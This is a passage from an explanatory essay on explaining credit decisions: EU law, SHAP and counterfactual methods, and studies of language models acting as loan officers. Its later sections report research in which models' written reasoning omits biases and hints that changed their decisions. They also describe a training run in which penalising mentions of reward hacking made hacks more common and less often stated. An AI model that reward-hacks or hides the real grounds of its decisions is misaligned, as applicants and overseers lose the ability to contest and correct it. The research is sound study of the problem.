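CK's right applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person played a real part. It applies when a company or authority uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Most credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Under such a rule, Ms Marsh could ask what part her risk score had played even if her officer had seriously considered her claim.

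Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed three sections of the Act on high-risk systems, which now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. It does not mention Article 86. But one of the three sections contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover.

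Under the amended Act, operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new starting date have to comply only if developers significantly change the design afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. On a plain reading, a bank that keeps its scoring software unchanged would not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have its duties under the GDPR.

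Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit the article's practical effect. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, is more hopeful. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) reads the CJEU's reasoning in CK's case as applying to Article 86 too, so that an explanation must tell people enough to decide whether to complain. BEUC wants official guidelines that make companies explain significant decisions without being asked, and promptly give reasons whenever they refuse to explain.

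### Dividing a score among its causes

Could a company produce the explanation that the CJEU asked for? How Dun & Bradstreet calculates its scores is not public, so an invented lender has to serve as the example. It uses this formula:

> Score = 2 × income in thousands of euros − 3 × number of debts

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and 4 debts scores 60 − 12 = 48, so the lender refuses her. She asks for the main reason.

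Lenders commonly answer such questions with a feature attribution method called SHAP, which relies on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. It starts from the average score of a comparison group and swaps in the applicant's own facts one at a time. The change in the average after each swap is that fact's contribution. Because the size of the change can depend on which facts went in earlier, the method takes the average over every possible order:

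$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φⱼ is the contribution of fact j, N is the full set of m facts, and S is any set of facts that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the average score when the facts in S take the applicant's values and the others take values from the comparison group. The square brackets contain the change in average score when fact j is added to S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before j. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the group's average.

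The order makes no difference with a formula as simple as this lender's. Each contribution is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group average.

| | Group averaging €32,000 and 2 debts | Group averaging €40,000 and 2 debts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group's average score | 58 | 74 |
| Contribution of income | 2 × (30 − 32) = −4 | 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 |
| Contribution of debts | −3 × (4 − 2) = −6 | −3 × (4 − 2) = −6 |
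| Applicant's score | 48 | 48 |

She failed mainly because of her debts when compared with the first group, and mainly because of her income when compared with the second. The applicant, the formula and the refusal are the same in both columns, and the arithmetic is right in both.

A lender might compare an applicant with everyone who applied last year or with everyone it accepted, and the main reason for a refusal can depend on which group it uses. An applicant who asks why the lender turned her down probably wants to know how she differed from the people it accepted, but a comparison with all applicants shows what was unusual about her. The CJEU did not discuss comparison groups. A lender that prefers to cite debts, because they sound more like the applicant's own doing, could choose the group that makes debts the main reason without writing anything false. "Your income was the main reason"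 is therefore incomplete unless the lender adds "compared with the customers we accepted".

Averaging over orders matters when facts interact. Suppose the lender takes off another 10 points from anyone who earns less than €31,000 and has more than three debts, and compares the applicant with one person who earns €32,000 and has two debts. Her score is now 38, which is 20 below his. If her income is counted first, it takes off 4 points and her debts take off 16. If her debts are counted first, they take off 6 and her income takes off 14. The Shapley method gives the averages, −9 for income and −11 for debts, which splits the extra penalty evenly. This is a reasonable convention, but it hides the most useful thing about the rule, which is that she could have avoided the extra penalty by changing either fact.

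Real scores also use more facts. With 24 facts there are almost 17 million possible sets, so software either uses shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model or estimates the answer from a sample.

### "You would have been accepted if"

A counterfactual explanation avoids comparison groups altogether. It tells the applicant what change in her facts would have produced a different decision. Under the lender's original formula she was 2 points short, so the letter could be brief:

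> We would have accepted you with an income of €31,000, or with three debts instead of four.

A counterfactual explanation is close to what the CJEU suggested for CK. CDBF considers it a good method and cites *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018), which proposed such explanations as a way to inform people without disclosing the algorithm. The applicant can understand the letter without mathematics, tell whether the lender had her facts wrong, and learn what to do next. The letter may also correct a false impression, since an attribution of −20 for income makes her chances look hopeless when another €1,000 would have been enough.

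But the lender chooses which change to mention. With dozens of facts, there may be hundreds of changes that would reverse a refusal. Choosing the smallest requires a judgment about whether €1,000 of income is a larger change than one debt. Some changes, such as being ten years older, don't help the applicant. Others take time, and the lender may have a new model or a higher threshold by the time she has paid off the debt.

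A true counterfactual can also leave out the factor that people would most want to know about. A second lender might use the same formula, except that it takes off 10 points for living in a certain district and accepts anyone who scores at least 40. The same applicant lives there and scores 38. The lender tells her, correctly, that it would have accepted her with three debts, since she would have scored 41. At another address she would have scored 48 with all four debts. The lender's letter passes a counterfactual test on the fact it names, but she won't learn about the district unless somebody tests that as well.

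The statement also doesn't show her whether the lender should count debts in this way, which is a question of justification. The statement must also come from the system that made the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet had worked out counterfactuals from the good score it disclosed to CK, it would have found nothing for her to improve.

### Attributions that disagree or mislead

Shapley attributions have a longer record of tests, some of which they failed. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could hide discrimination. SHAP and LIME, another popular method, feed a model many artificial cases with some facts swapped, which often look unlike any real person. The researchers built a model that detected these cases and used a harmless factor to decide them, but used race or sex to decide real people's cases. The attributions then pointed to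 the harmless factor. Carmichael and Scheirer described a way to detect and counter this trick in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023).

Because these explanations depend on a comparison group, a company can also manipulate them without changing the model. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023), by Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, considers a company that picks the comparison cases it gives to an auditor. Choosing them unevenly reduced the apparent influence of a sensitive factor such as sex, and the selection was hard to distinguish from a random sample. An auditor can guard against this by drawing the comparison group from the full data, if the company grants access.

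Honest companies also have trouble explaining decisions, because different explanation methods can rank the importance of the same facts differently for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that most had encountered such conflicts at work. The data scientists had no agreed way to resolve them and often chose the method they preferred.

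*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a 2024 paper by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves that for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some of the tasks people use them for, such as predicting how the output will change if a fact changes. These methods don't always fail, and they are exact for a simple formula like the invented lender's. But the result favours simply changing the fact and running the model again. An agency can do that whenever an applicant asks, and so can a court's expert who has the model.

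### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

The CJEU wants explanations so that people can contest decisions. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, ran a large experiment to test whether people contest the right ones. For this study, *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed each of 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications. Participants had to imagine that they were the applicant and that the profile details were true. They knew that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for correctly accepting or challenging its decisions.

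The researchers built the algorithm from real credit files. It was a decision tree, which sorts people by a short series of questions, and it predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Two of its five decisions were correct, one an acceptance and one a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- In one, the algorithm had used false data. It counted a debt collection account that the applicant's profile showed did not exist.
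- In another, it relied on a single fact, the applicant's debt collection accounts. It ignored an income of £180,000 and the fact that the applicant was using only 11% of the available credit.
- In the last, it failed to consider important facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant received one of four explanations at random. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, their sources and how the applicant compared with the average past applicant, but not how the algorithm used the data. The second listed only the facts that the algorithm considered, how important each was and whether it counted for or against the applicant, much like a feature attribution. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule to that combination, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

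The first column of figures gives the result for people who saw the simple list of data. The other columns show how many percentage points higher or lower the result was for each of the other groups.

| | List of all data | Facts considered | Combination | Combination and rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of the five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
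| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal from false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal from relying on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal from ignoring relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Called the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explaining how the algorithm worked made people slightly better at catching false data but considerably worse at catching bad reasoning. Only 31% of those who saw the exact rule challenged the refusal that ignored the £280,000 income. As a group, they also felt more confident than the people who saw only the list of data.

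Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who knew the algorithm's logic checked whether it had followed that logic and stopped asking whether the logic was good. The comparison between the last two groups supports this. They differed only in the rule, and adding it cut correct challenges by 12 points where the algorithm had relied on one fact. Participants may also have done poorly on ignored facts because the other explanations listed only what the algorithm used, while the simple list covered everything it could have used, with averages for past applicants. Participants could still see the income in the profile, but the explanation no longer drew attention to it.

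Every group got an explanation, so the experiment does not show that people are better off without one. The researchers used their own predictions of missed payments to decide what counted as a mistake, but a real lender may have other grounds for refusing someone. The participants had only a small payment at stake, and CK, who knew her own finances, might have been more stubborn. All three errors were refusals of people who should have got credit, but the 94% shows that participants did not simply object to every refusal.

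Even so, the results count against the idea that the fullest explanation gives the most protection. They fit the CJEU's view that sending someone the algorithm is not enough, and they suggest this holds even when the rule is short and readable. Robodebt's formula was also short and readable, but someone who checked only the department's division would have found nothing wrong. The researchers did not test the CJEU's suggestion of telling people what would have changed the result. That might help people notice that a lender has ignored their income, or it might lead them to pay a debt that should never have counted so heavily.

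Participants thought the explanations that harmed their judgement were more complete, so asking them which explanation they preferred would not have revealed the harm. Of those who saw these explanations, 83 to 85% could name the most important fact, compared with 67% of those who saw only the list of data. But knowing what the algorithm relied on didn't make them more likely to object to it.

### Language models as narrators

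A table of attributions is no use to most applicants, so lenders have started to consider using language models to turn the numbers into sentences. Another model calculates the score, and the language model only describes it. If a language model makes the loan decision itself, there may be no separate calculation to describe.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained two scoring models on records of 39,239 loans from the American lender LendingClub, with 24 facts about each loan. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts much as the invented lender does. The other, XGBoost, combines many decision trees and can capture interactions between facts.

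In one task, the researchers gave the language models a ranking of the facts by importance and asked them to return it as a list. Of the 3,000 answers, 2,999 were perfect. The other changed delinquencies in the past two years to delinquencies in the past two months. An applicant whose letter contained this small error would be accused of recent delinquencies that she may not have had.

The result applies only to ranked lists. The language models wrote no prose, so the test could not detect an invented cause or a sentence that presented a harmful fact as helpful.

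In the other task, the language models received the applicant's data, the predicted risk and whether the person had repaid, but no ranking. They had to name the four facts that most influenced the scoring model. The table shows the average share of those four that they identified, with and without two solved examples in the prompt.

| | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
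| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 facts at random would give about 17%, so without examples the language models did little better than chance, and in three cases they did worse. Geng and colleagues think the models probably relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. Such an answer would sound sensible to an applicant, and to most bank employees, while naming the wrong causes. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this kind of plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case.

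The weakness lies mainly in the task, because one applicant's data and a risk figure do not reveal the weights inside a scoring model, however capable the reader is. Newer language models may well guess better than these three, which are old by the standards of late 2026. A language model that could run the scoring model repeatedly, changing one fact each time, would have evidence of how each fact affects the result.

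*Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models* (Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three language models, from a small one to a large commercial one, could explain a scoring model's results in prose. It used data on American home loans from the mortgage company Freddie Mac. The explanations reliably named the factors that had mattered, but were less reliable on whether a factor had raised or lowered the risk.

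Misstating whether a factor raised or lowered an applicant's score can be worse for her than omitting the factor. If the letter says that her long-standing credit card counted against her when it counted in her favour, she may close the account and lower her score further. A lender can catch many such errors automatically by checking each factor and its direction against the attribution table before sending the letter. The check cannot correct the table itself if it used a convenient comparison group.

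Zandi and colleagues also found that the evidence supplied to the language models had more effect than the choice of model on how closely the accounts kept to the facts. A lender that wants better letters should therefore probably improve its attributions before paying for a better model. In the same study, credit professionals demanded stronger evidence from the explanations than other readers did. Applicants like CK usually aren't credit professionals, so a lender that tests its letters only by asking customers whether they are convincing will tend to approve letters that its own risk staff would reject.

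## Loan decisions by language models: are the stated reasons the real ones?

A language model that decides on a loan by itself reads the application, writes out its reasoning and ends with "approve" or "reject". Experiments have shown that this reasoning can leave out facts that changed the outcome, even though it looks like a transcript of how the model decided. A bank could copy a sentence from it straight into the applicant's letter.

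Few lenders use language models to make loan decisions yet. As Tripathy and Buckmann point out in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), these models usually predict repayment less well than established scoring models when the data are a table of figures. Language models interest lenders because they can also use free text, such as an applicant's account of why she needs the money.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tested small language models on real loan records and found that the models' explanations often disagreed with Shapley attributions. Attributions can mislead too, so a better check is to change one fact in the record and ask the model for a new decision.

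### One application in two versions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers. The researchers made up 2,500 applications, each a short text with details such as the applicant's job, income, credit score and reason for borrowing. For each attribute under test, another language model wrote two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that attribute, and the seven models decided on both. The researchers ran similar tests on hiring and university admissions.

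People who test for bias usually choose the attributes in advance. In this study, a language model proposed them after reading 30 of the applications, so the tests covered writing style and fluency in English as well as sex, ethnicity and religion. Another model checked whether the two versions of an application differed in anything besides the attribute being tested, and this check removed 42% of the proposed attributes.

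Arcuschin and colleagues call an attribute an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions:

- It shifts decisions in one direction more often than chance can explain.
- Where the decision flipped between the two versions, the model's written reasoning cites the attribute in at most 30% of cases.

The reasoning counts as citing an attribute if it uses the attribute as a justification, even indirectly, or dismisses it as irrelevant. Repeating the attribute in a summary of the application does not count. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, fair or unfair. A lender might want to defend a preference for carefully written applications, but it would first need to know that its model had that preference.

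### Counting the decisions that flip

The first condition requires a statistical test because a language model can give different answers to the same application, so some decisions will flip whatever the researchers change. Suppose that 2,500 pairs of applications differ in one added sentence about the applicant's religion, and a model decides as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Approved without the sentence | Refused without the sentence |
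| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved with the sentence | 1,100 | 140 |
| Refused with the sentence | 48 | 1,212 |

The model approves 1,240 applications with the sentence and 1,148 without it. The difference is 92 applications, or 3.7 percentage points.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, asks whether chance could produce such a difference. It ignores the 2,312 pairs that got the same decision twice, because they give no sign of a preference either way. If the sentence made no difference, each of the other 188 pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 94 would go each way. The test measures how far the real split is from an even one:

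$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(140-48)^2}{140+48}\approx 45$$

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs that flipped in each direction. By chance alone, the result would exceed 3.84 in about one test in 20, so testing 100 attributes would produce about five false positives. Arcuschin and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of attributes. With 100 attributes, the result would have to exceed about 12, and 45 is well above that.

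To check the second condition, someone has to read the reasoning in the 188 flipped pairs. If it mentions religion in 56 or fewer of them, religion counts as an unverbalised bias.

The test gives strong evidence about the model but much weaker evidence about any one applicant. If the sentence never counts against anybody, the 48 flips in the unexpected direction are random, and roughly 48 of the other 140 probably are too. That leaves about 92 applicants for whom the sentence changed the decision, but a single pair of decisions cannot show who they are. To find out whether an applicant was one of them, the bank would have to run both versions of her application many times. If the model approved 90 of 100 runs with the sentence and 20 of 100 without it, she would have a strong case that the sentence affected her result.

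### Reasons that change with the applicant

Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, assessed two loan applications from an invented applicant, Miguel Garcia, that differed only in one sentence about his religion. It refused one and gave as its reason that his debts were an insurmountable problem relative to his income. It approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts, and it didn't mention religion in either explanation.

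Across the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. When the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the model's responses mentioned religion.

A careful reader would probably accept either of the texts about Garcia on its own. Debt is a normal reason to refuse a loan, just as missing proof of rent was a normal reason to refuse Ms Marsh's benefit. The debts may well have contributed to the decision, but a letter that cited only the debts would be as incomplete as the letter from the invented lender, which left out the applicant's district.

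In another pair, a janitor with a poor credit score stated an income of $156,564 and asked for a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor" and rejected the application as possibly fraudulent. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Across all such pairs, the shift was 6 points, and the model cited ethnicity in fewer than 2% of the cases where its decision changed.

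The table lists the unverbalised biases the researchers found in the loan test. Each number is the increase in the approval rate, in percentage points. A range means they tested the attribute in more than one way.

| Model | Women rather than men | Ethnic or religious minorities | Good English | Formal style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1 | – | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | – | 4.8 | 4.4 |
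| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7–2.8 | – | 2.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5–1.7 | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.1 | – | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 2.2 | 2.0–2.2 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 3.7–6.0 | – | – |

An attribute marked with a dash may still have affected the model's decisions. The model may have cited it too often for it to count as unverbalised, the effect may have been too small to detect, or the researchers may not have tested it on that model. For instance, all six other models cited religion too often for it to qualify.

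Grok 4.1 Fast discussed sex and ethnicity far more openly than the other models. It discussed one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it would note an applicant's sex or ethnicity and call it irrelevant to underwriting. The researchers count this as citing the attribute, so a model that called ethnicity irrelevant could still be influenced by it without appearing in the table.

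In all three tasks, the shifts that the models left unstated favoured women and minorities. If such a model refused a white man a loan and the letter gave only his debts as the reason, he would have the same complaint as anyone else.

### How far to trust the paired test

The two versions of an application may differ in more ways than the researchers intended. One pair of applications to Gemma 3 27B, for a $73,937 holiday loan, was meant to differ only in formality. But the casual applicant said they had been "pretty good" about handling money and wanted "some great times", while the formal one said they had been "diligently managing" their finances and needed the holiday. A human loan officer might also treat those as different claims. Changing only the applicant's name is a cleaner test, though names can also suggest age or social class.

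Some of the smaller effects are uncertain. Of the 52 biases the researchers found in all three tasks, 17 have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. For example, the 1.7-point preference for women in GPT-4.1's loan decisions has an interval from −0.9 to 4.2. These intervals may be too wide, because the method used to calculate them is designed for two separate groups of applicants and doesn't account for the pairing.

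The method can also miss biases. It tests only attributes suggested by a language model, and it would not detect a bias if the model being tested cited a hobby typical of one ethnic group in place of ethnicity itself. To measure how much the method misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour or disfavour certain attributes. The method detected the bias in 34 of 40 such cases, and it correctly flagged none of the 40 cases in which the model stated its bias openly. However, the researchers chose these biases themselves, so the result does not show how many biases exist that nobody has thought to look for.

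### Hints that models follow without saying so

Researchers had found similar omissions before these loan tests. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues put cues such as a suggested answer into prompts, and the models followed the cues but gave other reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Their written reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so a long explanation may still be incomplete.

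Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights acknowledge the hints that change their answers. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, such as the user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest. The rate depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size.

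These percentages are approximate. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, because it is often debatable whether a passing remark acknowledges a hint. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger, but models with similar scores could easily rank in a different order with another method.

Real credit files may also contain hints, such as a branch manager's margin note saying "looks weak to me" or a record that another lender refused the applicant last year. Models acknowledged the user's opinion in only 53.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. A bank that wants an independent judgement should therefore remove such notes before giving the model the file, since it cannot count on the reasoning to reveal their influence.

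Young also compared the written reasoning with the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The search was crude, but the gap is large enough to matter for record-keeping. If the bank stores only the final answer, or writes its letter from that answer, it will lose most of the evidence that a hint played a part.

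A model could score well on tests of whether it discloses hints and still leave out what influenced its loan decisions. A suggested answer is easy to notice, while an applicant's writing style may only make the same debts look slightly worse. Training a model to reason at length does not seem to solve the problem either. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which has had such training, with a related model that has not, and found the same number of unverbalised biases in the loan decisions of both.

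### A model that passed the test

Some models treat paired applicants equally, at least on some tests. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair were identical except for the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and white Americans in the other. The model had to answer with a single letter for approval or refusal and wrote no reasoning.

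The model approved 27.27% of the applicants with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, of which 12 favoured the white-associated name and 10 the Black-associated name. McNemar's test gives a statistic of about 0.2, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With so few differing decisions, the true difference in approval rates is probably less than 1 percentage point.

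Tripathy and Buckmann then looked inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. At every layer, the researchers calculated the average difference between the numbers for the two groups of names. This difference grew through most of the 48 layers and nearly vanished in the last one.

To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added a multiple of it to the model's internal numbers while the model considered 32 applicants with white-associated names whom it had previously approved. In the middle layers, this turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Shifting the numbers the other way for applicants with Black-associated names had little effect. The imbalance was reversed in another model, Qwen2.5, and the intervention produced no reliable changes in a third, Llama 3.1.

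This result shows that Gemma still carries information about race that could affect its decisions if something activated it. It does not show that Gemma treated anyone unfairly, because the researchers had to amplify the signal many times over, which no real application would do.

Rewording a language model's instructions can make it approve fewer loans for applicants with Black-associated names. Tripathy and Buckmann used another language model to search for instructions that would do this without openly asking for discrimination. In the most successful of four searches, the instruction was to favour people whose name, region and general presentation resembled those of past successful borrowers. With this instruction, the model approved 37.6% of new applicants with white-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. The least successful search produced a gap of less than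 2 percentage points.

A bank manager could write a similar prompt without any thought of race, for example by asking for "people like our most reliable customers". A clean result from a paired test therefore applies only to the prompt tested. If the bank rewrites the prompt, it needs to test again.

### How training can make the reasoning less honest

Developers train models partly by scoring their attempts at tasks and adjusting the models so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A familiar problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For instance, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test and prints the expected result.

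Suppose the scoring system also checks the written reasoning and deducts points when the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A model can avoid the penalty by doing the task properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If the shortcut otherwise raises the score, training may favour taking it and leaving it out of the reasoning.

This happened at Google, where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The run was small, and Google did not use it to make Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the beginning of the run with the end:

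- Features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common.
- Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The training would have looked successful to anyone who judged it by how often the model mentioned hacking. In a similar run where the scoring system had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

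A bank could easily make the same mistake with loans. Grok's remarks about applicants' ethnicity would look terrible in a customer's file, and the compliance department might ask for a model that never makes them. Penalising the remarks would probably make them rarer but might not change the decisions. To target the decisions directly, the bank could penalise the model whenever it decided differently on two versions of an application.

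The written reasoning may become less informative even without such mistakes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found that its GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning when asked to. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observes that Google's Gemini models are better at this than OpenAI's.

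### Rewarding reasons that predict behaviour

Training can also make written reasoning more complete. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model when its reasoning helped someone else predict its behaviour:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and also answers it without the cue.
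2. A second model reads the question, answer and reasoning from the version with the cue, and predicts the answer to the version without it.
3. If the prediction is correct, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence.
4. The researchers train the model to write more like the faithful examples and less like the others.

On one set of logic questions, this raised the share of influential cues that the second model could detect from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Asking a model to be thorough or faithful was much less effective on its own.

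The training does not stop a model from following cues. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought it wasn't. Before the training, the model agreed with her and argued that the offence was minor. Afterwards, it explained why most people would call it wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then gave the same answer as before. A loan model whose reasoning disclosed its cues in this way might write that it had taken the applicant's religion into account. The applicant could then challenge the decision, and the bank would at least know about the problem.

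The method has mostly worked on cues similar to those used in training. When Hase and Potts used varied questions instead of planted cues, predictions improved by only about 2 points. The method also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a label marking it as incorrect. On a combined measure of detection and false alarms, scores for these cues rose from 53% to 57%, while scores for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. This could be a serious weakness in lending, where applicants most need to know what counted against them, although nobody has yet tried the method on loan files.

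Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest a more general approach, in which developers score related answers together and a model loses points for giving different answers when only an irrelevant fact has changed. Developers usually score each answer by itself, and each of the two texts about Garcia would pass. Developers can also use this approach to check whether a model's description of itself matches what it does, and correct the description or the behaviour if it doesn't. A bank should want to correct the behaviour if religion affects loan decisions, but would want an accurate description of how the model uses an applicant's credit history.

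### Reading a model's internal activity

If the text a model writes leaves things out, researchers can try to find them in the numbers inside the model. Lindsey says Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand models completely to building tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

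Attempts to map a model fully have produced disappointing results. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams got different maps of the same model. A pattern that seemed to stand for "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study, a popular mapping tool found no features related to race in Gemma, even though their own intervention had shown that Gemma encoded race and that this could change its decisions.

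Lindsey is more optimistic about tools that translate internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Like the model's stated reasons, the translations are plausible text that somebody has to check against the model's behaviour.

The paired test currently has advantages for a refused applicant. A tribunal can understand it, and a bank can run it without access to a model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not generally give their customers. Internal methods could be more useful for suggesting which attributes to test, because someone has to think of an attribute before the paired test can check it.

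### Does accountability need the real reason?

Nguyen and colleagues hold that accountability rests on the account an actor gives, whether or not it is faithful. This fits how we treat people. When a human loan officer cites an applicant's debts, nobody can prove that the applicant's accent did not affect the decision. Courts and tribunals work with the reasons officials give, and they still correct many bad decisions.

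Stated reasons are especially useful when a regulator can compare thousands of them. The two texts about the janitor contradict each other, because the same income cannot be both a sign of fraud and a strength. If a regulator found that a bank often doubted the incomes of one group and accepted similar incomes in another, the pattern in these post-hoc rationalisations would be good evidence of a problem, even if the regulator knew nothing about the inside of the model.

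Applicants can also use stated reasons to hold a bank to a standard. If a bank tells an applicant that his debts are too high, he can show that it lent to others with higher debts, and the bank must then explain the difference or change its decision. Sometimes a bad reason is enough to discredit a decision, whatever caused the decision, as with some of the short rationales that ChatGPT wrote about American humanities grants.

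The norms that auditors find in a model's stated reasons may depend on the question, however. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, had language models play one of four pirates who were dividing ten pieces of treasure, using cases that 150 people had already judged. The researchers varied what the models knew and what they had to decide:

- When a model saw only its own share and had to decide whether it was acceptable, its reasoning usually asked whether the share was worth at least a quarter of the total.
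- When it saw everyone's share, and how much the others valued theirs, it more often asked whether it would prefer somebody else's.
- When it had to choose between keeping its share and swapping, it mostly considered its own gain.

The main exception was a division in which no pirate would prefer another's share. The models tended to cite that fact regardless of the question. They also accepted imperfect divisions less often than people did.

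Han and colleagues identified these standards by reading the written reasoning of three models, so their account depends on that reasoning being reasonably faithful. The models' answers also changed with the question, and that finding does not depend on the reasoning being faithful. A council that asks a model "Is this grant adequate?" may get a different standard of fairness from one that asks "Should this family get more than that one?" In that case, the standard in the model's reasons comes partly from the official who wrote the prompt, and an auditor would be wrong to attribute it entirely to the model.

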